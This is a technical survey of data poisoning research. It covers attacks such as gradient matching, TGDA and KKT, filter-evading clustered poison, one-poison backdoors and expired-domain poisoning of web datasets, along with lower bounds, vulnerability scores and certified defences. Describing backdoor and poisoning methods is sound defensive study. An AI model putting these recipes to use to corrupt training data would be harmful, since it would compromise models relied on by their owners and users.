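The scores are less reliable for comparisons across different networks. With similar small networks, CIFAR-10 had much lower ratios than MNIST and, as expected, poisoning harmed it more. With ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 had higher ratios than MNIST did on the small network (6.36 against 4.58 for separation to spread), but known attacks still added more error to CIFAR-10 (13.7 points against 9.6). The more general Lethal Dose Conjecture applies to any learner, but it depends on the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs, which is usually unknown.

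### Groups within a data set

Class separation also affects how easily an attacker can harm one group. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* measures the difficulty of attacking a group as the smallest number of inserted points that makes a classifier get at least half the group wrong, divided by the number of clean training points. The experiments used 1,430 generated two-dimensional data sets that varied in the distance between classes and the amount of label noise, each split into 16 clusters. The resulting groups included 12,317 that needed at least one poisoned point to reach that error rate.

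They estimated the costs mainly with a method that Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, had developed. The attacker first chooses a target model, a set of parameters that would make the desired errors, and then steers training towards it:

1. Train a model on the clean data and any poison added so far.
2. Find the permitted point whose loss under this model most exceeds its loss under the target model.
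3. Add that point to the training set and repeat.

In one poorly separated data set of 2,000 points, the hardest group to attack needed 70 poisoned points, or 3.5%. In a well-separated one, the share needed ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%. When the classes overlap, most groups lie near the boundary, so a small shift is enough. The share needed depends much more on a group's position relative to the other data when the classes are far apart.

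A group's size and the clean model's accuracy and loss on it were all poor predictors of how much poisoned data an attack on the group needed. Two groups in the same data set had similar sizes and lay about equally far from the decision boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, but attacking one took half as much poisoned data as attacking the other.

Attack difficulty did correlate strongly with the extra loss on the clean data from misclassifying the group. To measure this, the researchers generated target models that misclassify at least half the group, took the one with the lowest loss on the clean data, and subtracted the clean model's loss. A small difference means that a model can get this group wrong while still fitting nearly everything else, so the clean data do little to prevent the attack. If other examples of the same class surround the group, any such model has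 to misclassify them too, which increases the difference.

The loss difference also predicted how much poison an attack needed for 2,736 groups in the Adult census data, defined by attributes such as occupation and sex. Vulnerable groups were harder to describe simply. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, attacks tended to need less poison when a larger share of the people with the group's attributes were high earners, but the amount still varied widely at similar shares. Attacking women in clerical jobs took 7% poison for those recorded as "not in family" and 2% for those recorded as "unmarried".

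Part of the correlation comes from the attack used to measure how many poisoning points are needed. Suya and colleagues (2020) prove that, for convex models with suitable regularisation, their attack gets closer to the target model as it adds points. In the proof, the number of points needed grows with the gap between the target model's loss on clean data and the clean model's. The score is therefore almost bound to predict how many points this attack needs, but a different attack could produce a different ranking.

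### Single inputs

Papers on targeted attacks usually report an average success rate over randomly chosen inputs. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, revised in September 2026, shows how much variation that average can hide. The researchers tried to make a network assign each of the first 100 aeroplane images in the CIFAR-10 test set to each of the nine other classes, which gave 900 pairs of image and wrong label.

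They used gradient matching, an attack that Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2021. A gradient lists how the loss changes with each parameter, and training moves the parameters against it. The attacker computes the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for the target image, then alters some training images, by amounts too small to see, until their gradient points in nearly the same direction. When the victim trains on these images with their correct labels, each step also pushes the network's prediction for the target towards the wrong class.

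The attacker altered 1% of the training images, and the researchers repeated each attack eight times. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but this describes few of the pairs well, because the attack succeeded every time for 58.67% of them and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%.

The researchers propose four scores to predict these differences:

- Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of correct predictions for an image across many training runs on clean data, checked after every pass through the data. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 runs of 40 passes, or 4,000 predictions per image.
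- Dominant prediction score (DPS) is the share of those predictions that went to the most common label, right or wrong. It doesn't require the true label.
- Poisoning distance, δ, is the length of the shortest single training step that makes a clean model give the image a chosen wrong label. If θ is the clean model's parameters and g is the gradient for the image with the wrong label, δ is the smallest η for which the parameters θ − ηg produce that label.
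- The budget lower bound, τ, is a minimum amount of poison for reaching the parameters at the end of that step.

EPA and DPS give one score per image, while δ and τ also depend on the wrong label. EPA takes the most computation because it requires 100 training runs. On the researchers' hardware, computing δ for all nine wrong labels took 1.3 seconds, and computing τ took about 30 seconds.

The idea behind EPA is that an image with a low score, whose predicted label keeps changing during training, is close to a boundary and easy to push across it. For each of the ten classes, the researchers attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded on 47.28% of the high-EPA images and 93.83% of the low-EPA ones. The model's confidence at the end of training was not a substitute for EPA. In one test, two groups of aeroplanes both had final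 confidence above 99%, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the group with higher EPA and 91% of the time on the other.

EPA is less useful for typical images than the comparison of the two extremes suggests. In a random sample of 200 aeroplane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The correlation for DPS was −0.095, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. Both measures correlated more strongly with the success of another attack, Bullseye Polytope, at −0.511 for EPA and −0.390 for DPS.

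DPS is also high when most training runs give an image the same wrong label, so the image looks safe although its EPA is low. For the fifth of CIFAR-10 test images with the highest DPS, the most common predicted label was almost always correct, but it was wrong for about 20% of the whole test set.

EPA was better at distinguishing vulnerable images from resistant ones when the poisoning budget was small. For dogs at a 1% budget, nearly every attack succeeded regardless of EPA. At 0.1%, the success rate was 26% for high-EPA images and 66% for low-EPA ones. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, high-EPA images were sometimes more vulnerable. In one test, gradient matching succeeded in 66% of attempts against high-EPA images and 25% against low-EPA ones. The researchers attribute this reversal to underfitting, since the network had only 500 training images per class.

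A test of δ and τ compared the easiest and hardest wrong labels for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Both scores should be higher on average for the harder label, and each was for eight classes. The exceptions were horses and cats for δ, and horses and dogs for τ. Both scores are useful for ranking, but τ comes from a theorem and its name suggests a stronger claim.

### What the budget threshold proves

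The theorem behind τ comes from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They asked how much poison an attacker must add before training can settle on one chosen set of parameters, θ. Training settles where the gradient of the total loss is zero. Write g for the average gradient at θ on the clean data, h for the average gradient at θ on the poison, and ε for the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. Then θ is reachable only if

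g + ε × h = 0.

Both g and h have one entry per parameter. Multiplying each entry by the matching parameter and adding up the results turns the condition into a single equation:

θ·g + ε × (θ·h) = 0.

For logistic regression with two classes, no example can make θ·h lower than about −0.278, whatever its features or label. The poison can therefore cancel the clean gradient only if

ε ≥ τ = θ·g / 0.278,

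with τ set to zero if θ·g is negative. With ten classes the constant is about 1.10 instead of 0.278, so τ is about four times smaller.

For two-class linear models, exceeding the threshold also guarantees that a suitable poison set exists, provided the attacker can use any feature values. Lu and colleagues call the change at τ a phase transition. For models with more classes and for neural networks, the condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. Limiting the attacker to realistic inputs cannot make the target easier to reach, so the threshold is still a valid minimum. Least-squares regression has no such threshold if features and responses can take any value, because a single point can then influence the fit as strongly as the attacker likes, and any positive budget is enough.

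The score is the τ of one choice of θ, the model that a single training step produces. A huge number of other parameter sets would also misclassify the image, and any of them would suit the attacker. The budget the attacker needs is at least the smallest τ among all these sets, which may be far below the score. A score above the attacker's budget therefore does not prove that the image is safe.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, too little poison to reach the target parameters could still do most of the same damage. For logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, they chose target parameters that lowered accuracy by 70.87 points. They reported a threshold of 1.15, which means more poison than clean data. They calculated it with the two-class constant, which they found more predictive in practice; the constant proved for ten classes gives about 0.29. They then ran an attack called gradient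 cancelling, which adjusts the poison to bring g + ε × h as close to zero as possible. With ε at only 0.1, below both thresholds, training could not have reached the target parameters, but it reached others that lowered accuracy by 63.83 points, 90% as much. This poison used pixel values outside the normal range. When the researchers clipped the values to that range, accuracy fell by 26.77 points.

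Similarly, in the study of groups, the attack needed 647 poisoned points to make a classifier get half of one group wrong when it used one target model, and 87 when it used another. The second target had a lower loss on the clean data, so the attacker used fewer poisoned points on changes unrelated to the group.

Suya and colleagues' 2020 paper has an earlier lower bound of the same kind, based on losses instead of gradients. Leaving out the penalty on large weights, it is

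number of poisoned points ≥ (target model's total clean loss − rival model's total clean loss) / (the most by which any permitted point can favour the target over the rival).

If the target model's total loss on the clean data is 300 higher than a rival's, and each permitted poisoning point can reduce that gap by at most 2, the attacker needs at least 150 points. With fewer, the rival would still have the lower total loss, so training would not produce the target. On three groups in the Adult data, the tested attack used 12% to 16% more points than this kind of lower bound, so no attack could have produced the same models with many fewer points. On MNIST 1–7, with a target error of 5%, it used 1,737 points against a bound of 874. In the later study of groups, most attacks came close to the lowest bound among the target models tried. The researchers concluded that choosing better target models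 was more likely to reduce the number of points needed than finding better ways to reach the same models.

An attack can still fail when τ is below the budget. For aeroplanes and their hardest wrong label, τ averaged 0.24% of the training set, but gradient matching failed 43% of the time with a budget four times that size.

The theorem also does not fully match these attacks. It assumes that the attacker adds points to an intact clean set, but gradient matching alters images already in that set. It also assumes that the gradient reaches zero, which training for a fixed 40 passes does not guarantee.

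## Why a measured attack does not bound the worst case

Running an attack produces a number, and it is tempting to take that number for the size of the danger. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The attack stayed within the poisoning budget and the constraint set.
2. It caused harm A.
3. No other permitted attack would cause much more harm.
4. Therefore the worst-case risk, W, is close to A.

Measuring the damage from one attack proves that the worst-case damage is at least that large. Proving that it is no larger requires showing that no other attack does more damage, and checking every attack is rarely possible. Without that proof, an evaluator learns almost nothing from a failed attack, because zero measured damage shows only that the worst-case damage is at least zero.

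Evaluators therefore support step 3 with indirect evidence. They may argue that several attacks give similar results, that a defence stopped every known attack, that real attackers know only the distribution of the data, or that the attacker can poison only a tiny fraction of the training data. Each of these arguments has a known counterexample.

### Several attacks agree

If attacks with different designs all do about the same damage, they may all be close to the maximum, or they may share an objective or search method that makes them all fall short of it.

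By 2022, the known indiscriminate attacks on neural networks seemed to pose little threat. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tested four of them, along with their own new attack, TGDA, on the full MNIST data set with a budget of 3%. They attacked logistic regression, a three-layer neural network and a convolutional network, a type designed for images. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each model lost. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

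| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

None of the older attacks lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by as much as a tenth of a point, but TGDA lowered it about 12 times as much as the best of them did. On CIFAR-10, the largest drop for a ResNet-18 rose from 2.05 points to 5.54.

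The older attacks also had weaknesses. In the min-max attack, the attacker maximises the loss that the victim minimises, measured on the clean and poisoned points together. This rewards poison that the network fits badly, even if predictions on clean images don't change. When Lu and colleagues gave their own attack this objective, the damage to logistic regression fell from 2.79 points to 0.02, and the damage to both networks disappeared. The improved min-max attack relies on convexity, which neural networks lack. Back-gradient crafts poisoned points one at a time and needed 2,153 hours for the convolutional network, compared with 75 for TGDA. Its earlier success was on only 1,000 training images, and small training sets seem to be easier to poison at the same percentage of poisoned data. Label flips lowered neither network's accuracy by more than 0.1 points, even with as many mislabelled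 images as clean ones.

TGDA uses a separate neural network to generate all the poison at once. This generator first learns to reproduce clean images so that its output looks ordinary, and every image keeps its correct label. The victim model then takes 20 training steps for each step of the generator, and each generator step accounts for how the victim's parameters would respond to a change in the poison.

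Two attacks can do the same damage without having reached the worst case. In the logistic regression column, improved min-max and TGDA both lowered accuracy by 2.79 points, although they work differently. Changing the schedule to 20 generator steps for each training step raised the damage to 3.06 points, with about ten times as much computation. Poison that TGDA had made for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy even more, by 3.22 points.

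In their 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues asked whether attacks on neural networks were weak because of poor optimisation or a real barrier. They compared TGDA with a method that overwrites a model's parameters directly, without any poison. Changing the convolutional network's parameters by at most 50% of their overall size lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. TGDA's poison had moved the parameters further, by 74%, but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. Much more harmful models therefore existed within the same distance, but it was unclear how much poison it would take to reach them. Lu and colleagues developed the threshold τ and the gradient-cancelling attack from that work.

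In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, Lu (2025) recalls that around 2022 researchers generally thought indiscriminate poisoning was "essentially harmless" to deep networks. He argues this conclusion may have been premature, partly because nobody had separated the difficulty of poisoning these networks from the limits of the attack algorithms.

### The defence stopped every known attack

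A defence can look strong because the attacks in the test ignored it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied defenders who remove suspicious examples before training. They tested five filters:

- The L2 filter removes points that are far from the average of their class.
- The slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages.
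- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the points it fits worst.
- The SVD filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data, and removes points that stick out from them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

Koh and colleagues tested five filters, each of which removed 5% of each class, against an attacker who could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, so an evaluation limited to those attacks would have rated all five as effective.

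They then designed attacks to evade the filters. The nearest-neighbour filter flags isolated points, so an attacker can evade it by putting many poisoned points in the same place. Clustering also helps against the SVD and loss filters, because a tight group of points pulls the SVD directions or the fitted model towards itself.

Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poison need not weaken the attack. Suppose the victim trains a support vector machine or logistic regression, and the permitted region for each class is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. Then any parameters an attacker can produce with varied poison, they can also produce with copies of just two points, one per class, without using more poison in total. The proof allows fractional copies. A defender could delete duplicates, but the attacker could add a little noise to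 each copy.

The L2 and slab filters are harder to evade with clusters because they depend on class averages, which 3% poison can barely shift. But this stability also lets the attacker work out roughly which points will pass and search only among those.

Koh and colleagues used these ideas to build three attacks. One, the KKT attack, steers training towards a target model with "decoy" parameters, which do badly on test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well. On the Enron spam data, this attack took 27 seconds to raise the error to 17%, whereas their gradient search took 286 minutes.

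The table gives the results for support vector machines at the 3% budget. IMDB is a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative. An attack counted as successful only if it raised the error against every filter, with each filter tested separately.

| Data set | Clean training examples | Poisoned examples | Clean error (%) | Error after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 4,137 | 124 | 3 | 24 |
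| IMDB | 25,000 | 750 | 12 | 29 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 54 | 1 | 8 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 13,007 | 390 | 0.7 | almost unchanged |

The Enron estimate rose as the attacks improved, while the data, budget and filters stayed the same. A gradient attack from earlier work, adapted so that its points would pass the L2 and slab filters, never raised the error above 10%. The improved gradient attack reached 21%, and the best attack reached 24%. Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation, a heavier penalty on large weights, could make the model easier to poison, even though it limits the influence of any single point.

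The attack failed on MNIST 1–7, but here there was also a theoretical reason to expect this. Steinhardt and colleagues had calculated in 2017 that no attack with a small budget could raise the error much if the defender used the L2 and slab filters. At a budget of 30%, results on the same data set show that a weak attack can greatly understate the possible damage. A gradient attack that treated the filters as fixed added 1.1 percentage points of error, a version that updated the filters as the poison shifted the class averages added 7.5, and a specialised attack from the 2017 work added 39. Koh and colleagues were unsure whether their gradient attack did worse because they had tuned it badly or because gradient methods suit large budgets poorly.

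*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) traces the weakness of such filters to their assumption that poison lies far from clean data. TGDA's poison, for example, was meant to resemble clean images, and removing the 3% of training points with the highest loss reduced its damage to the convolutional network only from 1.11 points to 1.10. Sever, a defence that removes points with unusual gradients, did better, cutting the damage to logistic regression from 2.79 points to 2.13. Lu and colleagues call Sever a potentially good defence, but suggest that an attacker might evade it by adding a constraint on the gradients when crafting the poison. Until somebody tests such an attack, Sever's result is evidence only about poison crafted without that constraint.

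### Real attackers know only the distribution

Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, proved that an attacker who sees the training set can sometimes do far more damage than any attacker who knows only the distribution it was drawn from. So although StatP and BetaPoisoning do a lot of damage without the victim's training set, their results don't show that the best attack based on the distribution is close to the best attack of any kind.

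Their theorem concerns feature selection, the task of finding which features really influence a response. A medical researcher might want to know which of thousands of measurements affect the severity of a disease, and a drug company might want an irrelevant one to appear on the list. LASSO regression can make this selection. It chooses the weights that minimise

total squared error + 2λ × (sum of the absolute weights).

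The penalty makes many weights exactly zero, and the features with non-zero weights are the selected ones. A larger λ selects fewer features.

Deng and colleagues compare two attackers, each of whom may add k poisoned rows of limited size and wins if the list of selected features changes. Both know the distribution, the algorithm and the budget. The data-oblivious attacker must submit the poisoned rows before the victim draws the training set, while the data-aware attacker sees the training set first.

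The theorem says that for any budget k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂ between 0 and 1, there is a problem with these properties:

- On clean data, LASSO finds the right features with high probability.
- No data-oblivious attacker wins with probability above ε₁.
- Some data-aware attacker wins with probability at least ε₂.

An attacker who knows only the data distribution could have a 1% chance of success where an attacker who sees the training data has a 99% chance. The limit on the first attacker, called data-oblivious, covers every possible strategy, so using the distribution more cleverly cannot raise the chance of success above that limit.

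The proof relies on chance correlations in the sample. LASSO selects a feature only if it is sufficiently correlated with the part of the response that the other features don't explain. In any finite sample, some irrelevant features will be correlated with that part by chance, and one of them may fall just short of selection. A few poisoned rows can then raise its correlation enough for LASSO to select it. Deng and colleagues call such a feature unstable.

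Suppose each irrelevant feature has a 0.1% chance of being unstable, independently of the others. With 5,000 irrelevant features, about 99.3% of training sets contain at least one unstable feature, and a data-aware attacker can look for it. A data-oblivious attacker knows that one probably exists but not which one. The limit on the size of each row prevents this attacker from pushing all the features at once, and an attack on a single feature succeeds only 0.1% of the time.

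Deng and colleagues also tested attackers who see part of the training set. They generated 300 rows with 500,000 features from a bell-shaped distribution and showed the attacker between 0% and 100% of the rows, in steps of 5%. The attacker picked the feature that looked most unstable in the visible rows and crafted poison to strengthen its correlation with the response. An attacker who saw no rows had to pick a feature at random and needed far more poison, on average, to get it selected.

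Partial knowledge of the data helped the attacker more on some real data sets than on others. On SMK and TOX, two noisy benchmarks for feature selection, even an attacker who saw half the rows could not identify the most unstable feature. On MNIST, which is less noisy, the amount of poison needed fell faster as the attacker saw more of the data.

The theorem shows that such a gap exists for some problems, but it does not imply that every problem has a gap that large. The gap depends on the attacker's goal. Raising a regression's average error mostly involves properties that two large samples share, but getting one irrelevant feature selected depends on chance patterns in one sample, which cannot be inferred from the distribution.

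An owner could also use this result defensively by keeping the training data secret. Deng and colleagues suggest this for cases where several parties train a model together using cryptography, so that each sees only its own data. They compare the hidden sample to the secret randomness in a cryptographic system, since the attacker may know everything else. In that setting, the relevant worst case is the most harm that any data-oblivious attacker can expect to cause. It may be much lower than W, but the owner still needs a proof that covers all such attackers, which a failed run of StatP does not provide. The protection also ends if the data leak, and it does not apply to training sets that anyone can download.

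### The budget is tiny

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough for a backdoor attack to succeed, even if the attacker doesn't know any individual training example. Earlier theory guaranteed success only with many poisoned examples or detailed knowledge of the clean data, which partly supported the assumption some evaluators make that an attacker with only a handful of examples can do little harm.

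In the simplest case, the victim trains a linear classifier with the hinge loss. The attacker picks a random direction and submits one training point at distance r along it, labelled with the class the attacker wants. The attacker can later add a multiple of this point, called the trigger, to any input.

The attack works because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most other directions. The attacker needs to know five quantities:

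- n, the number of clean training points;
- R, the greatest length of a clean input;
- C, the weight that training puts on the loss relative to the penalty on large weights;
- B, the largest score, positive or negative, that the classifier gives;
- τ, a limit on how far any clean point lines up with the random direction, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. The attacker chooses τ so that the limit holds with high probability.

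The attacker also needs to know the type of model and the learning algorithm. Suppose training finished with the poisoned point's score still below 1. The hinge loss on that point would still be positive, so the point would be pulling on the classifier with its full weight and adding C × r² to its own score. The clean points could lower that score by at most C × n × τ × R × r. The attacker therefore chooses r large enough that

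C × (r² − nτR × r) > 1.

The score would then have to exceed 1, which contradicts the assumption. This is always possible because r² grows faster than r. After training, the attacker adds B times the poisoned point to an input, which raises the input's score by at least B. The original score was at least −B, so the new score is at least 0 and the classifier chooses the attacker's class.

This guarantee requires a conspicuous poisoned point. With 1,000 training points, τ = 0.1 and C = R = 1, the poisoned point must be just over 100 times as long as the longest clean input. The required length grows roughly in proportion to the size of the training set, and a simple length check would catch the point. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection out of their analysis. Their theorem sets no fixed limit on how extreme the poisoned point may be, so it does not show that one point is enough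 under a tight constraint set.

Much shorter poison worked in their experiments, which tested linear models and neural networks on seven data sets, including Spambase, MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the classification tests, the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to every test input that carried the trigger, while accuracy on clean inputs fell modestly or not at all. For CIFAR-10, the attacker controlled one example alongside 50,000 clean ones, or 0.002% of the training data. On Spambase, CIFAR-10 and the Parkinsons data set of voice measurements, the poisoned point was no longer than the longest clean input. The trigger was also within that length on Spambase, but on CIFAR-10 it was about four times that length.

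The theorem for neural networks needs stronger assumptions. The networks must be very wide, have no bias terms (the constants that a layer normally adds), and keep their weights close to their random starting values. The attacker must also know how sharply the network's output can change near the poisoned point. In the proof for linear regression, the attacker can query the poisoned model to adjust the trigger.

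The attack is easiest in a direction that clean data never use, such as a pixel that is always black. Then τ is effectively zero, and the poisoned point need only be longer than 1/√C. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned linear model then makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as the clean model. An evaluator who measured only test error would find no harm, even though the attacker could control the prediction on any input.

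If a measured attack succeeds 100% of the time, it shows what the worst case is without a separate upper bound, because no attack can do better. When the success rate is low, another attack might succeed more often, so the measurement alone does not establish the worst case.

An attacker with access to web data may be able to poison more than one example. Lu cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who found that an attacker could poison about 40,000 examples in a web-scale image data set for $60. Such data sets often store links instead of images, so anyone who buys an expired domain that the links point to can change what later users download.

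### When an estimate is enough

Measured attacks show that the harm is real, which no upper bound can do. Even if a proof shows that error cannot exceed 35%, the true worst case could be 9%. Many estimates also take little compute, as the running times of StatP and the KKT attack show.

A realistic attacker may also fall far short of the worst case. In the 2018 experiments, the attacker knew the clean training set, the test set and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues grant that real attackers might lack some of this information, but argue that a defender should want protection even against those who have it. TGDA took 162 hours on eight graphics processors to poison ResNet-18. An owner who mainly expects crude, opportunistic attacks may reasonably prioritize stopping those over an optimal attack that nobody has found. But this reasoning can go out of date quickly as attacks get faster.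 The KKT attack did in seconds what had taken almost five hours.

Estimates are good grounds for action. One successful attack is enough to reject a claim that a defence works, or to justify checking a data source or delaying a release. Attacks and vulnerability scores can also help an owner decide which inputs to examine first, as long as nobody assumes that low-ranked inputs are safe.

An owner needs a worst-case bound to promise that nobody who controls 1% of the data can change a particular decision, to decide how many unvetted contributors a system can tolerate, or to rely on a published defence that attackers can study.

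Measured attacks can also mislead a comparison of two models' security, because an attack may suit one model better than the other. On MNIST, the best of the four older attacks did 31 times as much damage to logistic regression as to the convolutional network, while TGDA did 2.5 times as much.

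## What a certificate against poisoning states

A certificate, the proof behind an upper bound on harm, has four parts, and changing any of them produces a different claim:

- a threat model, which fixes what the attacker may change and how much of it;
- a training procedure, including any filtering of the data;
- a property of the trained model, such as a test error below 7% or an unchanged prediction on one input;
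- a proof that the property holds for every data set the attacker could produce.

Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, so that the proof also covers anyone who knows less. In *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), for example, the attacker even knows the network's starting values.

### Soundness, completeness and chance

A sound method never certifies a false claim, and a complete one certifies every true claim. For the learner that averages 100 numbers, the proved limit of 0.0476 is sound but too loose to certify the true claim that the shift stays below 0.03. When an incomplete method fails to certify a prediction, the owner cannot tell whether the prediction is vulnerable or the proof is too weak.

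Incompleteness often comes from a relaxation, which replaces the set of models the attacker could produce with a larger one that is easier to analyse. Anything true of every model in the larger set is also true of every model in the smaller one, so the method stays sound. Sosnin and colleagues attribute the incompleteness of several certificates for neural networks to relaxations. They also describe a sound and complete method for label poisoning in graph neural networks, but it analyses a simplified network that matches the real one only in the limit of infinite width.

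A deterministic certificate is always correct if its assumptions hold, while a probabilistic one has a small, stated chance of being wrong. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, note that defences in which many models vote include both kinds. If the chance of error is 0.1% per prediction, an owner who certifies 10,000 predictions should allow for about ten false certificates. Whether a certificate holds can also depend on which training data happened to be drawn. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, distinguish learners whose certificates hold for every training set from those whose certificates hold only for most sets drawn from the distribution.

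Certificates also differ in whether they cover overall loss or a single prediction. A bound on overall loss does not protect any particular input. Even if a proof limits test error to 7%, a targeted attacker may still be able to make a chosen input one of the errors. A certificate for a single prediction gives a certified radius, the largest poisoning budget that provably cannot change that prediction.

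An evaluator can combine many such certificates into certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions are provably stable at a given budget. No indiscriminate attack within that budget can reduce accuracy on the test inputs below this figure. The figure is often pessimistic because it is calculated as if the attacker could use a different poisoned training set for each input, whereas a real attacker must use one set for all of them.

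A certificate for a model that generates text must also define what counts as "the prediction". *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses two definitions. A stability certificate guarantees that no token (a word or part of one) changes, and a validity certificate guarantees only that the attacker cannot induce a specific harmful output.

### Bounding the loss after outlier removal

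Gao and colleagues describe *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) as the first study of certified overall risk under poisoning. The defender removes outliers with the L2 and slab filters, then trains a support vector machine on the remaining points. The attacker knows the defence and the clean data, and may add εn points to n clean ones. In the first version of the defence, the filters use the true centre of each class, so poison cannot influence which points they accept.

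The bound comes from three changes to the quantity of interest, the test loss:

1. Replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data. The two should be close if the data set is large and the model is suitably regularised.
2. Add the loss on the poison. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the total.
3. Assume that the defender trains on all the clean data, including points that the filters would remove.

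Training finds the model with the lowest total loss, and the attacker wants that minimum to be as high as possible. The result is the minimax loss, M:

M = max over permitted poison of { min over θ of [clean loss(θ) + ε × average poison loss(θ)] }.

The maximum is hard to calculate directly, but any single model θ gives an upper limit on it:

M ≤ U(θ) = clean loss(θ) + ε × (greatest loss of θ on any permitted point).

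Suya and colleagues' general bound has the same form. Every model θ gives a valid upper limit on M, but some limits are much tighter than others. If ε is 0.3, a model with a clean loss of 0.02 and a greatest permitted loss of 2 gives a limit of 0.62, while a model with a clean loss of 0.05 and a greatest permitted loss of 0.1 gives a limit of 0.08.

Steinhardt and colleagues search for a good θ by repeatedly finding the permitted point that the current model fits worst and adjusting the model to reduce its loss. The lowest U(θ) reached during the search is the upper bound on M. The points found form an actual attack, and the loss it causes is a lower bound. For convex losses, the gap between the two bounds shrinks towards zero as the number of poisoned points grows.

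This method gave an upper bound on the error of 7% for MNIST 1–7 with 30% poison, and 10% for Dogfish. No attack tested pushed the error above 4% on either dataset. The IMDB film reviews were far more vulnerable. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filters used the true class centres. The bounds were also looser on text, partly because word counts must be whole numbers and the upper bound is computed without that restriction.

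The first and third changes are approximations, so Steinhardt and colleagues call their bounds approximate. The third requires that the filters remove no clean points that matter much to the model. This is a substantial assumption, since one of their suggested settings removes 30% of the data. The proof also needs a convex loss, because the bound assumes that training finds the lowest minimum. With a neural network, an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum instead.

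A real defender has to estimate the true class centres from data that may include poison. In this setting, Steinhardt and colleagues' specialised attack, with 30% poison, raised the error on MNIST 1–7 by 39 points, to 40%. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1% to 22%. The MNIST attack put almost all the poison in one place, which moved the estimated centre of a class and rotated the slab filter. The poison could then lie far beyond the centre of the opposite class and still pass the filter.

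The 7% bound applies only to filters that use the true centres, so the 40% error does not contradict it. Steinhardt and colleagues' reassuring result for small budgets does cover estimated centres. It puts the worst-case training loss on MNIST 1–7 at no more than 0.12 for budgets up to 5%. But that calculation is less rigorous because it uses random sampling to search for the worst way to divide the poison among four points. The search can miss the maximum, which would make the bound too low.

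Calculating any of these bounds requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues intend them for comparing defences at the design stage, not as guarantees for a deployed model.

### TRIM and its global optimum

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM alongside their attacks on linear regression. The defender receives n clean points mixed with αn poisoned ones and knows both numbers, but not which points are which. TRIM then works as follows:

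1. Fit a model to n points chosen at random.
2. Keep the n points that the model fits best.
3. Fit a new model to those points, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops changing.

Jagielski and colleagues prove that this procedure always stops, and in their experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most. Their accuracy theorem concerns the problem TRIM tries to solve, which is to choose n points and a model together so that the loss on the chosen points is as low as possible. Call the best possible model θ̂. The theorem says that there is a set D′ of (1 − α)n clean points for which

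MSE of θ̂ on D′ ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) × (loss of the clean model on the clean data).

The clean data are one possible choice of n points, so the lowest achievable loss cannot exceed the clean model's loss. At most αn of the chosen points are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean, and their total squared error is no more than the total for all n. Dividing that total by (1 − α)n instead of n gives the factor 1/(1 − α), which equals 1 + α/(1 − α). When α is 20%, the factor is 1.25.

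TRIM may not return θ̂, because it can stop at a local minimum, and Jagielski and colleagues say that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the global one. In most of their experiments, TRIM's error was less than 1% above the clean model's. That is much lower than the theorem's 25%, but it is an empirical estimate from the attacks they ran.

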